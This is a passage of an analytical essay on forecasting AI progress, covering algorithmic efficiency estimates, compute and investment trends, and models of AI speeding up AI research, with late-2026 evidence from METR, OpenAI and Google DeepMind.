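A time trend in the scaling law also implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline, so some of the savings evidently overlapped.

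They then repeated the comparison at several sizes, with an LSTM as the baseline. LSTMs were the main type of network for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a fairly high loss, and 29 times less at a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7.

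Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers and the change in balance. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may thus have come from developers using more compute on methods they already had. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, the total gain from algorithms was only about 20-fold.

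The measured rate of algorithmic progress then depends on which older method the analyst uses as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so growth by that comparison is zero.

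If gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress more than either analyst in the example expects. In the extreme case, all 10 points a year come from running existing methods at larger scale. Each order of magnitude of compute then adds 16.7 points, so halving compute growth doubles the time needed to gain 50 points to 10 years, and stopping it ends progress. Estimation errors for compute and algorithms would still be negatively correlated, but the future growth rates of compute and algorithms would rise and fall together.

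The evidence for this extreme case is limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that extrapolating to frontier training runs spans about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the result a lot. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale.

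*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the problem is small if developers measure progress often enough. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10 × 10^25 FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. That figure overstates the gain available without extra compute, so Davidson repeats the comparison at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match what the new ones achieve with 1 × 10^25, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

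Davidson invented these figures to show the method, but the reasoning is sound. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year, so a method assessed soon after its discovery has had little chance to become more valuable. The inflation is much worse if an analyst assesses the method after compute has grown a thousandfold. The reply therefore does little to defend estimates that span a decade, and it rests on a guess about how AI companies measure progress internally. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes a similar middle position and treats such innovations as only weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress.

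### Better data or better models

The 2024 study could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gains, drawing on Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge adds that algorithms themselves seem to have recently contributed more, for example through reinforcement learning.

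An experiment published in September 2026 measured the effects of training recipes and datasets separately. The researchers took a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a compute budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 relative to the oldest, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Per year, data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 and recipes by a factor of 1.24.

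Multiplying the separately measured gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. But when the researchers replaced the 2019 recipe and dataset with those of 2025 together, efficiency grew by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Noise and extrapolation may explain part of the gap. Still, as in the LSTM experiments, multiplying separate gains gave a total nearly three times too high. A forecaster who splits algorithmic progress into finer components to improve accuracy, then multiplies their gains, could introduce an upward bias.

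The same split between data and models may not hold at the frontier, where training runs use about a million times more compute. Small models have little spare capacity, so they gain a lot from careful filtering, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to models are also meant mainly to keep large training runs stable, and a small experiment cannot detect that benefit. The experiment mostly used selections from the same web crawl and did not cover synthetic data or material that developers buy from experts.

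The split matters for forecasting because the two kinds of progress could slow for different reasons. Filtering can extract only so much from a fixed stock of text. If most past gains came from filtering, efficiency growth might slow even while research budgets and compute keep rising. But better data can improve models without larger training runs, so a chip shortage would slow this kind of progress less.

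### Why the published rates differ

Some of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each score on a combined benchmark index. That amount fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level and by nearly 60 in a weighted average. The factors for single score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 because some of the trends were fitted to very few models. Epoch AI lists the median of 16 among its published estimates, along with the analyst's overall guess of 20 times a year and an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

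Matching an existing model's capabilities is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which makes them use more compute when they answer, and developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. To measure progress at the frontier, an analyst has to estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody carries out that training run, so the estimate depends on an extrapolated scaling curve.

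Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend as much on the chosen level of performance as on the method. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu show that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. At 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, the same calculation gives a halving time of 0.67 months.

Other estimates concern the price of running models rather than training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is close to the 2024 figure for training, but partly by coincidence, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run need not make it cheaper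 to train.

| Quantity | Factor per year | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | Methods and data quality |
| Gain over an LSTM at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Mostly two innovations that pay off at scale |
| Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6 (1–50) | Methods, data and some later training of the finished base model |
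| Public recipes and datasets at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | Methods and data in small models |
| Training compute to catch up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | Methods, data, distillation and reasoning training |
| Price of running a model at a fixed science score | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | Efficiency in use |

These six figures do not all measure the same rate, so averaging them would not make a forecast more accurate. A forecast of when the largest developers will reach a new capability needs a rate for the frontier, at the scale of compute they will use. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting when smaller developers will be able to copy that capability. If a forecaster multiplied the catch-up rate by the growth of the largest training runs, about 5 times a year, effective compute would seem to grow 80 to 300 times a year, even though some of the small models were efficient only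 because part of their training relied on compute already used for a larger model.

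## How investment moves compute and algorithms together

The split of past progress between compute and algorithms matters most when compute growth changes. The most likely cause of such a change is a change in funding, but that would probably affect algorithmic progress too.

### What the money buys

AI developers spend their funds on training runs, experiments, data and staff. Experiments, in which researchers train models to find out which changes to their methods work, use most of the research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training compute is a tenth of OpenAI's total research compute.

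Developers can also buy data, for example by paying people to build the tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) compares such data to compute, because a developer can keep accumulating it by spending more. The benefits of bought data count toward algorithmic progress, and that part of algorithmic progress would slow as soon as budgets did.

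Much of this money has come from investors. Epoch AI cites optimistic projections from December 2025 in which Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. If investors had stopped funding the company, it would have had to cut several inputs at once.

Higher spending also raises the price of compute, so each dollar buys less. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much of a tight supply. A forecaster who missed the boom would have underestimated spending but overestimated how much compute each dollar would buy. The second error offsets only a small part of the first, since OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year.

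### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues describe the link between investment and progress with two equations. The first makes capability, measured by METR's time horizon *H*, depend on effective compute:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute, and *F* is a smooth function whose shape they leave open. The second equation describes research, and comes from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

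d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *X*^λ

*X* is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. (This β is unrelated to the one in the scaling law for loss.) Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *a*:

*a* ∝ *X*^λ / *A*^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, but faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which lowers it again. The rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If experimental compute grows at rate *x*, this steady state is

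*a* = (λ/β) × *x*

If a developer stopped expanding its experiments, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would decline toward zero.

Time-horizon growth *h* then depends on the growth of training compute, *c*, and of algorithmic efficiency:

*h* = ε × (*c* + *a*)

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, *r*, so

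*h* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *r*

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If the model is right, ε must also have been constant, which means *F* is a power law. As long as *F* remains a power law, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve time-horizon growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If compute grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms by 0.48, the time horizon should double every 7.7 months, which is close to the 7 months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

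### What happens when compute growth halves

Suppose a target requires 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and compute and algorithms grow at these rates of 0.56 and 0.48. The table compares the assumption that algorithms keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to compute with the assumption that their growth changes in proportion to compute growth. The second assumption corresponds to a λ/β of 0.86, not far from the 0.95 estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

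| Compute growth | Algorithms | Total growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 1.04 | 5.8 |
| Halved | Independent | 0.76 | 7.9 |
| Halved | Follow compute | 0.52 | 11.5 |
| Doubled | Independent | 1.60 | 3.8 |
| Doubled | Follow compute | 2.08 | 2.9 |

Halving compute growth slows progress by 27% if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, and by 50% if it follows compute. If a forecaster correctly predicted the slowdown but wrongly assumed independence, their forecast would be 3.6 years too early. The same mistake in a boom would make the forecast only 0.9 years too late, so ignoring the link causes a larger error when progress is slow.

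The link between compute and algorithms also magnifies the effect of errors about investment. If a forecaster overestimates investment growth by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, they overestimate effective compute growth by the same amount when algorithmic progress is independent of compute, but by 0.28 orders of magnitude a year when it depends on compute.

The row that applies depends on why compute growth slows. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly, but developers will not have to cut their experiments. If the lost growth is a factor of 1.4 a year, total growth falls from 1.04 to 0.89 and progress reaches the target after 6.7 years. A funding shortage would reduce both training and experiments, so the rows in which algorithms follow compute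 would fit that case better.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *F* is a power law, then plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after the constants. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised the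 share of variation explained to 94.9%.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but most of the time horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. Only Llama's were measured directly on METR's tasks, and less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two model families and the curve may still flatten at the top.

The test also does not check the most important assumption in the halved-compute example, which is that researchers would find better methods more slowly if they could run fewer experiments. It compares models built with the same methods, so it shows only how capability depends on compute.

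### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected spending

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues multiply the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth by projected compute growth. For spending up to 2030, they use OpenAI's projections, as the press reported them in September 2025. After 2030, they assume that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assume that FLOP per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

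AI then completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later than 50% on tasks of a given length, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further tenfold increase in compute adds less to the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, with an R-squared of 0.972. Under that curve, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

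These dates illustrate the effect of one company's spending plan, and developers have already departed from plans of this kind. Compute grows at nearly its old rate until 2028 in both scenarios, so rapid progress in 2026 and 2027 would not be evidence against the later delay.

### How closely algorithms follow compute

METR researchers made a milder assumption in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on compute to slow time-horizon growth somewhat, but thought more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. That investment would help if developers could turn money into better methods without more experimental compute, for example by hiring researchers. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, hiring has no effect because experimental compute is the only input to research.

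They relax this assumption in an appendix, where research depends on both compute and staff, with a weight of 0.67 on staff. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

With the growth rates in the halved-compute example, the same coefficients give a slowdown smaller than 45%. Algorithmic growth falls by 0.95 × 0.33 × 0.28 = 0.09 orders of magnitude, from 0.48 to 0.39. Total growth falls by 35%, and the target arrives after 8.9 years. Most of the difference arises because staff and compute growth account for only about 0.31 of the original 0.48, and the calculation leaves the rest unchanged. The 45% figure is therefore less robust than it looks. But Whitfill and colleagues also point out that hiring and compute depend on the same investment. If both slow equally, the fall in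 total growth returns to 50%.

The model also omits the possibility that AI could do research itself. It assumes that more labour, human or artificial, cannot speed up algorithmic progress when compute is the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this. If AI labour can replace experiments, the proportional relationship no longer holds.

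Assuming a steady state is a smaller problem, at least for distant dates. After compute growth halves, algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate, and slower compute growth slows that adjustment. If λ is 1, the half-life of the adjustment is about 13 months, compared with 6.5 months at the old rate. Better algorithms found during the transition shorten the forecast in the example from 11.5 years to about 11.0. Redwood Research guesses that progress slows two or three years after compute does, and this delay would matter more for forecasts only a few years ahead.

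Developers can also protect the growth of their largest training runs by giving experiments a smaller share of research compute. Suppose training initially takes a tenth of research compute, and a developer keeps it growing by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year while the total grows by only 0.28. Training then takes 19% of the total after one year, 36% after two and 69% after three. Under the steady-state formula, growth in effective compute slows from 0.76 orders of magnitude in the first year to 0.71 in the second and 0.53 in the third, when experimental compute starts to shrink. An analyst who tracks only training compute would miss this slowdown, because training compute grows at the same rate in all three years.

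It is also hard to tell from past data how strong the link is, because compute and staff grew together. Data from a period when growth in research compute slowed but hiring did not, or the reverse, would be much more informative.

### Whether compute growth is holding

The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year.

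Leading developers' compute spending is growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's compute, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If developers' compute instead grew 2.5 times a year, the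 rate at which new capacity is growing, its growth would slow by a third, from 0.60 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about half a year, but building a new chip factory, which a $300 billion investment might require, takes four to five years. Investors are also unlikely to commit such sums before seeing returns on the previous round. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. It says the effect could be half as large.

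That slowdown has yet to appear in OpenAI's budget. The company's compute spending grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that this spending would triple to $50 billion in 2026. Lead times should matter most later, when developers need new factories as well as new buildings.

### Who pays for the growth

A few large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, own most of the data centres. Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown 23%. By extending these trends, Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Analysts now expect the five companies to spend more than their operating cash flow over the fiscal years 2026 to 2028, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI* (2026).

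The companies are borrowing to cover the gap. By June 2026 they had raised $255 billion in debt and equity, more than twice the 2025 total (Axios, *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*, 2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

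So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion of this for chips. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the unguaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

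That reading is reasonable for the near term, but the guarantees also tie the companies together. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would bear losses just as it lost a customer. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) quotes an interview in which Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a blow to one company's profits could spread quickly through the industry. This makes a slowdown that hits many developers together more likely than separate setbacks.

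Revenue is the main reason to expect lenders to keep lending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. If models improved less than expected, the loop would also slow later progress, because there would be less revenue to pay for compute. Revenue growth may already have slowed within 2026, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

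Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then level off at between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If spending stayed flat, new capacity would grow only as fast as chips improve, which is about 30% (0.11 orders of magnitude) a year by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 0.40 orders of magnitude a year now.

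But these analysts' forecasts have recently been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, an increase of 0.18 orders of magnitude in half a year. A forecaster who underestimated research compute by the same factor would eventually underestimate effective compute by 0.33 orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than two, if algorithms follow compute as in the halved-compute example.

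## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research

In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, only experimental compute speeds up research. But developers now also use AI to write code, run experiments and check results. A better AI model therefore helps researchers find better algorithms, which improve the next AI model. A forecaster who includes this feedback loop has to judge whether it will speed up or slow down.

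### The loop and the forces against it

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. A weak effect at any stage can keep the loop from accelerating.

Ideas also get harder to find, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equations. Until recently, developers made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if progress speeds up but compute growth does not, AI must contribute more and more labour just to hold the new pace.

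Experiments still need compute. If AI made a team ten times as fast at writing code but the team had no more chips, it would soon spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this slows AI-driven research progress depends on how far extra labour can replace compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or finding bugs before a run starts.

### Growth that depends on its own level

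A simple law captures both possibilities. Let *E* be effective compute relative to today, and *g*₀ its present growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. Suppose that

growth rate = *g*₀ × *E*^*f*

If *f* is zero, growth stays constant. If *f* is positive, growth speeds up as AI improves, and if *f* is negative, it slows down.

To find the arrival date, let *x* = log₁₀ *E*, the number of orders of magnitude gained so far. Then

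d*x*/d*t* = *g*₀ × 10^(*fx*)

Moving the terms in *x* to one side and integrating from 0 to the gap *D* gives

*t* = (1 − 10^(−*fD*)) / (*g*₀ × *f* × ln 10)

As *f* approaches zero, this becomes *D* / *g*₀. If the target is 6 orders of magnitude away and growth starts at 1 order of magnitude a year, reaching it takes 6.0 years at *f* = 0. At *f* = 0.1 it takes (1 − 0.251) / 0.230, or about 3.3 years. At *f* = −0.1 it takes (3.981 − 1) / 0.230, or about 12.9 years.

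| *f* | Years to gain 2 orders of magnitude | Years to gain 6 | Years to gain 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| −0.05 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 25.9 |
| −0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 64.5 |

Feedback has little effect on the forecast for a near target but dominates it for a distant one. The errors are also lopsided. For two values of *f* equally far from zero, the slow arrival takes 10^(*fD*) times as long as the fast one, or about four times as long when *f* is 0.1 and the gap *D* is 6.

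If a forecaster's best guess for *f* is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 80% range for a gap of 6 is 4.0 to 9.6 years. That is wider than the range of 4.5 to 8.8 years in the earlier worked example, which combined uncertainty about investment, hardware and algorithms. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the range is 2.8 to 16.5 years.

Past data do little to narrow this down. At *f* = 0.05, growth is only 26% faster after two orders of magnitude of progress, which is easy to miss when estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more.

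It is also hard to calculate *f* from its causes. Suppose that compute is fixed, research labour rises in proportion to *E*^*v*, and the exponent α measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If β again measures how much harder ideas become to find, growth is proportional to *E*^(α*v*) / *E*^β, so

*f* = α*v* − β

A forecaster must therefore subtract one uncertain number from another of similar size. If α*v* is 0.50 and β is 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 10% of its value, then *f* is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.067. The median arrival time is 4.3 years, but the 80% range is 2.7 to 7.8 years.

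The law has to fail eventually if *f* is positive. At *f* = 0.1 it implies infinite effective compute after 4.3 years, so a realistic model needs limits on compute and on how efficient algorithms can become.

### How two forecasting models represent the loop

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model uses the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can do all the coding at an AI company. It then projects how effective compute will grow as AI coding speeds up research. The size of that speedup depends on how soon a shortage of compute for experiments limits research.

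After coding, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researchers at this, it can replace the whole research staff. Better taste lets developers learn more from each experiment, whereas extra coding labour adds less and less when chips are scarce.

In the fastest simulated runs, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of capability then takes less time than the one before, even without more compute. In other runs the acceleration fades, and further progress requires more chips. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%.

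Only some of the parameters come from data, and the group calls the others intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out automated chip design and production, which could speed up the later stages.

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, represents the loop more compactly. In the model, *q* is the share of AI research work that AI can do. People concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *q*). The multiplier is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%.

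The share *q* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If *E*ₕ is the level at which AI does half the work, the multiplier can also be written as

1 + (*E*/*E*ₕ)^*v*

Here *v* measures how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Well below *E*ₕ, the multiplier is close to 1, and growth depends mainly on staff and compute. Far above *E*ₕ, labour rises almost in proportion to *E*^*v*, so for fixed staff and compute the model approaches the simple law with *f* = α*v* − β. Kwa's dates depend so heavily on *v* and β because β is subtracted from α*v*, so a modest change in either *v* or β can turn acceleration into a slowdown.

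### When assumed acceleration outweighs the data

*Timelines Forecast*, the 2025 model by Lifland and Jurkovic, supplied dates for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected that this built-in acceleration largely determined the result, regardless of the measurements.

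In a simplified version of the curve, the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Starting from a time horizon of one hour, AI reaches 20,000 hours, about ten years of human work, in 39 months. Starting from one second, it gets there in 47 months. A starting point 3,600 times lower therefore moves the forecast date back by eight months, compared with almost five years if every doubling took 5 months.

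Lifland accepted some of the criticism but defended a trend that becomes faster than exponential. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so a trend that reaches such an AI by a particular date must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This is a good reason to expect faster growth at some point, but it does not establish when that growth begins or how strong it is. The forecast date depends on both, and the measurements available in 2025 did little to constrain them. The AI Futures Model, published afterward, assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before full coding automation, which was a large part of why its dates for that milestone were three to five years later.

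### What developers reported in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on the strength of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

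This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

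METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80% figure.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

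Doubling the rate of overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Suppose compute grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms by 0.48, as in the halved-compute example. If total growth doubles from 1.04 to 2.08 while compute growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve by 1.52 orders of magnitude a year, which is 3.2 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase about tenfold.

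Cotra's version of this calculation gives 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after allowing for the easy ideas researchers have already used up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around 5 times and estimates that it would be about 8 times under the AI Futures Model.

Direct evidence on labour is mixed. Anthropic's engineers contributed 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa reasoned that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, eight times the code would make them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and would fall further if AI's code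 is wordier. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

With the growth rates above, a labour gain of 2.8 would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3, and a gain of 12 by a factor of 2.1. The disagreement about researchers' productivity therefore spans most of the lower half of METR's range. Kwa's estimate is also older and covers only coding agents.

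OpenAI has reported faster research but hasn't given a comparable figure for overall progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI thought agents were meaningfully accelerating research but expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as code written and experiments run.

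In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) examined how uneven the gains were. Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to AI development.

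In Kwa's model, automating 46% of the work would multiply labour by only 1.9, because people would still have to do the rest. A tenfold gain would require 90% automation. These figures probably understate the gain, since agents can also help with tasks they cannot finish alone. Even so, high success on some tasks need not produce a large overall speed-up.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, states that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

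The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view in late November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. In that article, the term covers any AI help with designing, training or debugging new models, so AI could be a major factor without yet having changed the capability trend. The October report is stronger evidence on the trend because it includes measurements.

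### Feedback or a one-time step

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that the labs differ because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A lab that adopted it late would show slow progress, then a burst as it caught up. The burst would look like acceleration compared with the lab's own slow past, but there would be no reason to expect it to compound.

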